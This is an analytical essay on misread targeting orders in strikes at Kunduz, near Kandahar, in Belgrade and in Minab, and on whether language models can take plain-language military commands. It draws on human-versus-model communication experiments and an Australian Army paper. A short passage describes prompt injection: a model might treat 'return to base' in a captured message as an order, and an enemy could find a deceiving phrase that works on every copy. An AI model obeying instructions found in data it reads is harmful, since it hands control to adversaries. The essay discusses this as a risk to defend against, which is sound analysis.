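MSF disputed parts of the American account. Central Command said the hospital had no internationally recognised symbol that the crew could readily see at night, while MSF said the building was lit and had the charity's flags on its roof. MSF also said the attack lasted about an hour. It called for an independent investigation because, it argued, the American military should not be the only judge of its own conduct. Central Command accepted that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but said the failures did not amount to a war crime, a term it said was typically reserved for intentional acts. MSF did not accept that a lack of intent settled whether the attack was a war crime.

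MSF also asked why nobody had called off the attack, given what the crew knew. The coordinates and the description pointed to different buildings, and the crew had seen the coordinates point to two different places. A drone system in that position should treat the conflict as a reason to hold fire, whichever source it usually trusts more.

### A battery change near Kandahar

On 5 December 2001, American special forces and Afghan fighters loyal to Hamid Karzai, Afghanistan's next leader, held the village of Showali Kowt, about 10 miles from Kandahar. Taliban fighters were still on the ridges across the river. An American airman on the ground worked out the distance to them and radioed coordinates to a B-52 bomber. The 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb landed among the Americans and their allies.

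The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* cites unnamed defence officials who said the airman had changed the batteries in his satellite-navigation receiver and had not re-entered the target. The receiver automatically displayed its own position after a battery change, and he read out those coordinates as the enemy's.

On this account, the airman knew where the enemy was, and the bomber crew interpreted his message correctly. But the coordinates on his receiver's screen had changed from the target's to his own. A format check would have accepted them, and a read-back would only have repeated them.

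Comparing the target with the sender's own position could have caught the mistake. Any target close enough for the bomb to endanger the sender should prompt a question, such as whether he wants a strike on his own location. The receiver's designers could also have left the target field blank after a battery change, or labelled the display "own position" in large letters. Drone software needs similar protection if it restarts during a mission. For example, if it fills an empty target field with the last known position, it can turn a missing instruction into a precise but wrong one.

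The cause was not obvious at first. CNN (2001) quoted Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who said the coordinates could have been wrong from the start, or someone could have sent, received or entered them incorrectly. He added that the weapon might even have had a bent pin. Any of these faults could put a bomb in the same place, so no one could identify the cause from the crater alone.

Even basic facts changed after the first reports. On the day of the strike, *Third U.S. Service Member Succumbs to 'Friendly Fire' Wounds* (Rhem, 2001) relayed a Pentagon statement that the bomb had landed about 100 metres from the troops. The Los Angeles Times later reported that it had landed at the feet of a group of Afghan fighters. Three Americans died. The Pentagon first reported six Afghan deaths, but local people put the number at about 25, and a Central Command spokesman said he had no reason to challenge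 their figure. The newspaper published the battery explanation while the military was still studying the strike, so the explanation rests on anonymous officials rather than a published inquiry.

### A street address in Belgrade

NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during its air campaign against Yugoslavia. American intelligence officers had meant to target the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military. They had its correct street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but the bomber needed coordinates. *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), testimony to Congress by CIA director George Tenet, explains how the officers derived coordinates from the address.

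They used three maps, none of which showed the directorate's building or the embassy's current location. One officer estimated the building's position by intersection and resection, two methods soldiers use to find distant points on a map. In the usual form of intersection, a soldier draws lines from two known positions toward an object and marks where they cross. Tenet said that these methods give only an approximate location and that nobody should use them to aim bombs. The officer's estimate fell on the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate.

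Once the officer had turned the estimate into coordinates, nothing showed that they were estimated. The CIA reviewed the target in three meetings, but nobody explained or questioned how the officer had located it. The file contained no warning, so military reviewers assumed the position was accurate. A language model that recalls a location to six decimal places creates the same false impression of precision. Tenet concluded that anyone who proposes a target in a city should state how confident they are in its location and what evidence they used.

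The reviewers also searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other places to avoid near the target. The databases still listed the Chinese embassy at the site it had left in 1996, about four miles away, so the search found no problem. Another check compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had already put into a database. Tenet called this process circular, because it could confirm that the two records matched but not that either was right.

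Some American officials had visited the Chinese embassy at its new address, and a 1997 report gave the correct address. But the address never reached the databases, and nobody asked the officials. The reviewers were trying to confirm the directorate's location, so they had no reason to ask where the embassy was. They might have discovered the mistake if someone had asked people who knew Belgrade what stood at the coordinates, without mentioning the directorate.

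One intelligence officer had doubts about the building. He had learned of the proposed target by chance and remembered that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned an officer at the military headquarters in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported his memory. He did not manage to pass it on before leaving for a training course. He returned on 7 May and learned that the strike was planned for that night. When he called Naples again, the aircraft was already on its way.

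He tried to explain that the building might not be the directorate's headquarters. According to the CIA, the people he spoke to thought he meant that it was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate, though not its headquarters. Recollections of the call differ. "This may not be the headquarters" leaves open what the building is, and the listeners assumed an answer that gave them no cause for concern. "We don't know what this building is" would have been harder to misunderstand.

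The bombing killed three Chinese journalists. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* called the CIA's explanation "a little, well, goofy" and said Beijing would not accept Washington's apology. Tenet insisted no one had knowingly targeted the embassy. Treating the strike as an error in locating an address means accepting the American account.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according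 to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The American government had not confirmed a death toll when the Pentagon announced a formal investigation in March, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

The school had once shared a compound with a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a fence separated the two by 2016 and that the school had its own entrance. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. But American records still classified it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays a New York Times report on the preliminary inquiry, says that Central Command created the target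 coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The Minab error differed from the one in Belgrade, where the Americans had the right description of their target but the wrong location. In Minab, the coordinates led to the building the planners had selected, but the description of it was years out of date.

Several people or systems had detected the change. According to Bloomberg, one analyst noticed it as early as 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab, that the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. They said officials ignored these warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike.

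Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack had left less time to finalise targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If rechecking each one took 30 minutes, an invented figure, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about a week for 12 or 13 people. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the school. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have caught the mistake.

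Software had a role in the planning, but its contribution to the error is disputed. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data sources and helps commanders choose and manage targets. People involved in the inquiry said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. They also said some personnel relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

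The Bloomberg and CNN accounts are hard to reconcile because in one, people waited for a warning that the software did not give, while in the other, they ignored its warnings. Both could be true if they refer to different programs or groups of staff, but only the inquiry's records could settle this.

There is less evidence that a language model was involved. Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026) reports that an Iranian diplomat told the UN Security Council on 24 November that the United States had used both Maven and Claude, Anthropic's language model, to identify targets and provide coordinates on 28 February. This accusation comes from one side in the war and does not show that Claude selected or misidentified the school. None of the accounts of the inquiry describes a language model misinterpreting an order. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an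 Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) describes a later test in which models often marked the school as a target in recent satellite images, but notes that the test does not link any model to the strike.

On these accounts, a person or program that interpreted the order perfectly would still have struck the school and killed the same people, because the order gave the school's coordinates. Preventing the attack required someone to ask what the building was used for by then and to have the time and authority to act on the answer.

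The explanation may still change, because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry's report by early December 2026. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to delay it until at least after the elections, although people familiar with it said it had been nearly complete for months. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. They said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence".

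### Where each strike went wrong

The table separates the four stages for each strike. It relies on the official explanations for Belgrade and Kunduz, and on unnamed officials for the other two.

| Strike | Information about the target | What people sent | How the receiver interpreted it | Checks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | Correct address, but an estimated position about 300 metres off | Coordinates with no warning that they were an estimate | Reviewers treated them as accurate | Databases had the embassy's old address, one check was circular, and a late warning was unclear |
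| Near Kandahar, 2001 | Enemy position known | The sender's own position | As sent | The sender did not notice that the display had changed |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Correct | Correct coordinates and a description that fitted two buildings | The crew chose the wrong building | The crew lacked the No Strike List, headquarters missed a match, and confirmation relied on the description |
| Minab, 2026 | School still listed as a military site | Coordinates of the school | As sent | Staff ignored warnings to verify old data, and no civilian-harm team reviewed the site |

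Kunduz was the only case in which the receiver chose a target that the sender had not meant. The last telephone call about Belgrade also involved a misunderstanding, but by then the coordinates had been wrong for weeks. A better interpreter of language might have helped in those two cases. It would not have helped near Kandahar or in Minab unless it had also checked the message against other information, such as the sender's position or the date of the intelligence.

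The boundaries between the stages are debatable. Kunduz could be classified as an equipment failure because the trouble began when the sensor pointed to a field, but the crew went back to the hospital even after the sensor later pointed to the right building. Most of these strikes required more than one failure, so naming a single cause for each would hide the other chances to stop it.

### Why disasters do not give an error rate

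To calculate how often people misread orders, a researcher needs two numbers:

error rate = orders misread / all orders given

Calculating an error rate requires the number of mistakes and the number of orders. Investigations of disasters cover only a small share of the mistakes and don't count the orders. In his testimony on Belgrade, Tenet said that the United States and its allies had flown thousands of sorties and struck many hundreds of targets in 78 days with very few errors, but he didn't give a rate. One wrong target in 500 would be 0.2%, and one in 5,000 sorties would be 0.02%. Neither figure is based on the number of orders, and neither includes mistakes that someone corrected in time.

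Suppose that people misread 200 of 10,000 strike orders, a rate of 2%. Confirmation catches 150 of these errors, and the other 50 lead to strikes. In 40 of those strikes, the weapon hits empty ground or does no damage that anyone reports. The other ten cause serious harm, and two of them lead to published investigations. Counting only published investigations would give an error rate of 0.02%, a hundred times too low.

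The same method can also make one armed force appear to misread orders more often than another when both misread them equally often. If a second force also misread 200 orders but caught only 100 of the errors, it would carry out twice as many wrong strikes and, with everything else the same, have four published investigations instead of two.

Studying only disasters also makes checks look less reliable than they are. In the example, confirmation caught three-quarters of the errors, but investigators examined only the errors it missed, because the ones it caught never led to a disaster. Kunduz therefore shows that people can confirm the wrong building, but not how often this happens.

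Investigators are more likely to examine a strike on a hospital, an embassy or a future national leader than one on an empty field. They also have to decide what counts as an error. Jelinek (2002), writing for the Associated Press, describes a Central Command report on ten incidents early in the war in Afghanistan. The report attributed some of them to communications and procedural errors, but maintained that there were no targeting errors in a raid at Hazar Qadam, where American troops killed 16 people and captured 27. None turned out to belong to al-Qaeda or the Taliban. A researcher counting wrong targets would include this raid if they went by its outcome, but not if they relied on the military's classification.

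Reliable rates of misreading would have to come from a complete set of routine orders, including those that caused no trouble. A military exercise could provide such a set if observers recorded every misreading, even those corrected in time. The rate might still not hold in combat, where people are more tired and under fire.

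## How machine misreadings differ from soldiers' misunderstandings

Investigations of wrong strikes can't show whether people or language models misread orders more often, because nobody counted how many orders were given. A fair comparison has to give both the same task. A few laboratory experiments do this, but they use pictures of baskets or abstract shapes rather than trucks and bridges. Most other evidence covers only people or only models.

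Five points matter when comparing soldiers with language models: how much background they share with the sender, how they use the commander's purpose, whether they notice when they are unsure, how they clear up misunderstandings through conversation, and how likely many of them are to make the same mistake at once. Trained soldiers also fall short on these points, as two famous orders show.

### The guns at Balaclava

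On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, the British commander Lord Raglan watched from high ground as Russian troops prepared to remove guns from small forts they had captured that morning. He sent his cavalry an order to advance "to the front" and prevent the enemy from carrying away "the guns". Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry in the valley below, later said that he could see neither enemy nor guns. He asked Captain Louis Nolan, who had brought the order, which guns Raglan meant. Nolan made a gesture that Lucan took to mean the Russian guns at the far end of the valley. The Light Brigade, more than 600 horsemen, rode towards them under fire from three sides, and about 110 men died.

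"The guns" was clear from Raglan's position but not from Lucan's, much as "the white truck" can be clear to an operator but ambiguous to a drone. Raglan had earlier ordered the cavalry to take any opportunity to recover the heights, where the captured forts stood. If Lucan had read the two orders together, he might have worked out which guns Raglan meant.

Lucan noticed that the order was unclear and asked about it, and Lord Cardigan, who led the Light Brigade, objected that there were enemy guns in front and on both sides. Both men still obeyed. Historians disagree about who was most to blame. Some fault Raglan for giving an order without considering what Lucan could see, and others fault Lucan for not pressing his question. Still others blame Nolan, who may have pointed the wrong way or just waved in anger. He died at the start of the charge and never gave his account.

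### Discretion at Gettysburg

On 1 July 1863, the first day of the Battle of Gettysburg in the American Civil War, Confederate troops drove Union forces back to a hill south of the town. The Confederate commander, Robert E. Lee, told Lieutenant General Richard Ewell to take the hill "if practicable", but to avoid a general engagement until the rest of the army arrived. Ewell did not attack. The Union army kept the hill and won the battle two days later.

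Ewell knew which hill Lee meant but had to decide how much risk Lee wanted him to take. Critics say he wasted the best chance of the battle. His defenders reply that his men were tired and disorganised, that one of his three divisions had not arrived, and that Lee offered no reinforcements. Freestone cites both battles as examples of people misinterpreting vague orders, but the description fits Balaclava better, because Ewell followed his order if he was right that an attack was impracticable. A drone group told to cross a river "if practicable" would face the same problem, because the phrase gives no limit on acceptable losses.

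One popular explanation is that Lee was used to giving such orders to Stonewall Jackson, who would have taken "if practicable" as encouragement to attack. Jackson had died in May, and Ewell had led his corps for only about a month, so on this view he did not share the meaning the phrase had for Lee and Jackson. Nobody can test this now, but psychologists have measured how two people develop such private meanings.

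### How partners come to share a description

Common ground is the information that two people share and know they share. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) observed how it built up between eight pairs of Stanford students. The partners sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 cards showing abstract tangram figures. One partner, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times with the same figures, in a new order each time.

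One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms out in front, but by the fourth round called it just "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and their speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. The pairs put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place.

In the first round, directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive card, but in the last round they used only 0.4 fewer. If they had simply been saying just enough to distinguish each figure from those that remained, the decrease should have been the same in every round. By the last round, they were relying on descriptions that their partners had already accepted. Earlier experiments had also found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could answer.

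Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this by the principle of least collaborative effort, which says that partners try to reduce their combined work, not just the speaker's. A perfect first description would take time to plan and might be too complex to follow. The speaker also can't know in advance what the listener will accept. It is often easier to offer a rough description and let the listener accept, question or replace it. In one exchange, the director described a person carrying something, and the matcher asked whether it was the one pointing to the left. The director used the matcher's description in the next round.

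A commander and a drone operator who have worked together for weeks might both use "the usual bridge" to mean the same bridge. The phrase saves time, but a new operator may not know which bridge it refers to. Software that wasn't part of the earlier conversations initially lacks the same information.

### Giving people and models the same task

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to people and to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. One partner, the director, described 12 baskets with no obvious names, and the other, the matcher, had to pick them out from 16 and put them in order. The partners communicated by typed chat over four rounds. The 89 pairs covered every combination of person and model.

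Pairs of people got 80% of the baskets right in the first round and over 90% in the last, while using fewer words. Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies started at 92.2% and fell to 76.6%. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round and used no fewer in later rounds. When the model directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. When a person directed the model, the arrangement closest to a commander giving orders, accuracy started lower than in any other combination and did not improve.

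GPT-5.2 received the full text of the conversation, so a lack of information doesn't explain these results. It sometimes added new details to descriptions that had already worked, which could mislead its partner, and sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Part of the decline therefore came from losing track of the task rather than misunderstanding a description.

The main experiment ran GPT-5.2 with no extra reasoning so that it would answer quickly. Zeng and colleagues also tested pairs of GPT-5.2 copies with more reasoning, but ran each setting no more than twice:

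| Reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 92.2% | 90.1% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Low | 100.0% | 91.7% | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 91.7% | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| High | 91.7% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100.0% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models still showed no sign of building common ground, because accuracy did not rise steadily and the conversations stayed long. But with reasoning, the pairs finished about as accurately as people did. The table has too few runs to show that reasoning solves the problem, but enough to question whether the fall to 76.6% is typical of current models.

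Other experiments also found that models don't adapt to a partner as people do. According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell tested five leading models on tangram figures in 2025. Pairs of people improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while pairs of models did not develop shared descriptions in a comparable way. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that model agents can succeed at such games without forming agreements specific to a partner. A model can therefore identify the right object without learning how its commander uses words.

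Training may change this. Zeng and colleagues cite 2025 work in which models trained to form short shared descriptions shortened their messages by up to 26%. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes adapting Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, for the same purpose. Neither result shows that a model could learn a commander's habits during a mission.

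These experiments measure how partners build common ground during a task, but not the background that soldiers bring to it, such as basic training, shared exercises or a sense of what their commander normally wants. This background could plausibly give soldiers an advantage over models, but the experiments didn't test that, since the participants were students or online workers. A model may, however, know more written doctrine than a young soldier.

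### Noticing doubt and resolving it

In the tangram experiment, matchers asked for more help when they needed it, before they and the director had settled on terms. They asked the director to expand on a description in 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last. A commander would want roughly the same from a subordinate.

Language models tend to ask too little or too much. In RoboAbstention, they almost never questioned an instruction that fitted two objects. In the basket experiment, GPT-5.2 routinely asked for confirmation, even when the description was clear, and often repeated the description in full. People usually replied "ok" or "got it". The model's instructions suggested confirming when necessary, but the model did not adjust its questions to its partner's needs.

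Asking questions did not always help. In some conversations between two copies of GPT-5.2, the matcher asked a question, the director clarified the description, and the matcher still chose the wrong basket. Some people who worked with a model director asked questions and then gave up. An operator who gives up like this might start approving whatever a drone reports.

Conversation between people can also be less useful than it seems. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) reports results from 83 tangram games. The first time a figure came up, matchers who answered the director chose wrongly 20% of the time and those who stayed silent 23%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But matchers may have spoken up mainly when a description was hard to follow, so the comparison may understate how much talking helped.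 The evidence that conversation repairs misunderstandings is stronger over several rounds, where partners can reuse what they have agreed on.

None of these experiments put anyone under fire. At Balaclava, Lucan knew what to ask, but his question did not clear up the order. The crew at Kunduz asked for more detail and still attacked the hospital. It is debatable whether a model would have done better, because no public test appears to have given soldiers and models the same unclear orders under time pressure.

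### Using the commander's intent

Commander's intent is the purpose of an operation and the result the commander wants. It lets subordinates adapt when the plan no longer fits. If the purpose of the sample order is to get early warning of enemy vehicles, a soldier who finds the bridge destroyed might watch the nearest ford instead. The order doesn't state its purpose, so the soldier would need to have heard it elsewhere or worked it out.

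Soldiers often misread their commander's intent. In a US Army experiment published in 2000, four battalion commanders wrote orders for a defence, including statements of their intent. Their 16 company commanders studied the orders and wrote their own. Each company commander then received two reports of unexpected events, such as a blocked route or an easy success, and said what he would do. The battalion commanders had already said what they expected the company commanders to do.

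The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 decisions as matching their intent. But three of these matched only by coincidence, because the company commander had misinterpreted the situation, and another three differed substantially from what the battalion commander wanted. That left 11 real matches, or 34% of the total. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for one week to 21 months, but the longer-serving ones did no better. Those who failed generally didn't refer to the statement of intent, and some of them disagreed with their superiors about what terms such as "delay" meant.

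The 34% comes from only 32 decisions, so it is not a reliable rate for all armies. The result does show that officers with shared training and a written purpose can still make very different decisions. It also counts against the idea that serving together is enough to prevent this, although the company commanders could not ask questions as they would in a real operation.

Researchers could repeat the experiment by giving a language model the same orders and reports, but no public study appears to have done so. Whether models would use a commander's intent better or worse than officers do therefore seems to be untested. A model might refer to the statement of intent more reliably than the officers who ignored it. It might also justify a bad decision by linking it convincingly to the commander's purpose. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin,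 who work for the US Army, warn that a model's explanation of its recommendation may also be made up.

### Freestone's argument

Freestone warns against commanding machines in ordinary language for high-stakes work because of differences like these. Everyday speech depends on context. Freestone's example, "She didn't like those and we all know why", is clear among friends but means almost nothing to a stranger.

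Training and standard procedures make military orders more explicit, but the orders still rely heavily on what soldiers have in common. Freestone quotes research on commander's intent that gives avoiding casualties as an example of a purpose commanders may leave unstated. Neither a person nor a machine can find such a purpose in the words of an order alone.

Freestone describes two more differences. Soldiers can feel guilt, lose face or go before a court martial, which gives them reasons to communicate honestly and carefully. Software has no such reasons, so it can't hold a place in the chain of command as a soldier does. Models can also be deceived by prompt injection, because they receive instructions and information through the same channel. If a captured message includes the words "return to base", a model that reads it may treat them as an order. People also fall for false orders. Freestone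 predicts that they resist better than models do, but notes that research has not directly compared how easily each is persuaded.

Accountability may make a soldier check an unclear order, but fear of blame may also make him obey one he doubts, as Lucan and Cardigan did.

Freestone does not want the Australian Army to avoid language models altogether. The paper recommends using them to summarise documents, translate and search databases. For riskier systems it recommends:

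- structured formats for instructions, where practical
- a back-brief, in which the system restates the user's intent in its own words
- further training of models on vetted military material only
- human approval before any action outside the system
- no orders issued by software agents, and no direct link between them and command systems, except in simulations or tightly controlled tests.

A rigid format removes much of the ease that makes a language model attractive, and a back-brief takes time. Freestone accepts that these measures would reduce misunderstandings but not that they would make the systems suitable for high-stakes tasks. In the paper, high-stakes tasks include any with even "moderate" consequences, so directing drones in combat would clearly qualify.

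Another recommendation is to freeze models when they enter service and restrict their memory of earlier exchanges, because this makes them more predictable. It would also stop them from building common ground, since a frozen system with no memory would have no more information about its commander on the hundredth mission than on the first. Freestone acknowledges that a model able to learn from its users would misinterpret them less, but advises the Army to wait until such learning is safe.

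Soldiers also command each other in ambiguous language, so ambiguity alone can't show that machines are unsuited to command. That conclusion also requires that machines cope with ambiguity worse than soldiers do, and that an army should tolerate less risk from machines than from people. Freestone makes both claims, but the paper provides no measured rates for the first. The second is a judgement about acceptable risk, which a better model would not necessarily change.

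### Two replies and the case for plain language

One reply to Freestone is that developers can give a model the missing context, including the map, the orders in force and the relevant doctrine, which it can search faster than a soldier can. This would help with much of what the sample order leaves out, such as which Santa Rosa is in the area of operations. But a model may fail to use the context it has, as GPT-5.2 did with its record of the conversation. Some context is also not written down anywhere, such as what Lee and Jackson had come to understand by "if practicable".

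Another reply is that some failures are easy to fix. Better prompts made models in RoboAbstention far more likely to abstain, so such failures are not an unavoidable result of using ordinary language. But the needless confirmations in the basket experiment suggest that it is harder to get a model to recognise when it doesn't need to ask. Together, the replies weaken the claim that models can never be suitable, but they don't show that any current model is suitable.

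Supporters of plain-language control, such as the officers behind the Pentagon's orchestrator contest, want to let one person direct several kinds of vehicle without learning separate controls for each. Freestone agrees that ordinary language is accessible and flexible, and says these qualities are the main thing an army would lose by insisting on rigid formats.

Devices that avoid ordinary language can also cause errors, as a receiver's display reportedly did near Kandahar. A commander who has to choose from a list may pick the closest option instead of the one he wants, and a form has no obvious place for "if practicable".

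The case for language interfaces would be stronger if a study showed that commanders directing the same mission make fewer mistakes in plain language than with menus. None of the studies described here makes that comparison. Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin take a middle position. They describe language interfaces as one use of language models that armies are considering for tactical systems, but they would rather have people and models work as a team than delegate decisions to the model.

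### One misreading, a thousand times

Soldiers who hear the same unclear order may interpret it differently because they have different experiences, but drones that run copies of one model are likely to share a misreading. Statisticians call such errors correlated. As with the ten drones and two bridges, correlation changes how the mistakes are distributed but not their average number.

Suppose that each of 1,000 receivers has a 1% chance of misreading an order. On average, 10 of them get it wrong. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically varies from that average, is:

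standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Here n is the number of receivers, p is the chance that each one is wrong, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means all receivers are right or wrong together.

| Correlation | Average number wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
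| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

Suppose 1,000 recipients each misread 1 order in 100. If their errors are independent, usually between 4 and 16 of them misread a given order. If the correlation is 1, all 1,000 misread the same 1 order in 100 and nobody misreads the others. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the standard deviation ten times as large as it is with independent errors, so a force could go a long time with few mistakes and then have very many at once.

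These figures are illustrative, because no public study appears to have measured how strongly misreadings are correlated among copies of a model or among soldiers. The correlation among soldiers is certainly above zero, since they learn the same doctrine, use the same maps and may share the same wrong belief about the enemy. A chain of command can also spread one person's error. At Balaclava, more than 600 men rode down the valley because of how one general interpreted an order, although Cardigan had objected. Copies of a model might also disagree more than the comparison suggests, since random choices and different camera views can lead them to different plans.

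The basket experiment is weak evidence that copies of a model interpret descriptions alike. Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies did better than pairs that combined GPT-5.2 with a Google or Anthropic model. GPT-5.2 directing Claude Opus 4.5 got only 25.0% of the baskets right in the first round and 8.3% in the last, though again with no more than two runs. Copies sometimes chose the right basket when the description was wrong. These results don't measure how often two copies make the same mistake, but they are a reason not to treat their agreement as an independent check.

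Using different models to check each other might reduce shared errors. Each model should interpret the commander's original words, because the mixed pairs did badly when one model worked from another's description. Different models can still share a weakness. In RoboAbstention, nearly all of the models guessed which of the matching objects was meant.

If every copy of a model misreads "screen" in the same way, testing one copy can reveal the error, and one update can correct them all. Correcting a thousand soldiers takes much longer. But an update can introduce a new error into every drone on the same day. An enemy who captures one drone could also search for a decoy or phrase that deceives it, then use the same trick against the rest.
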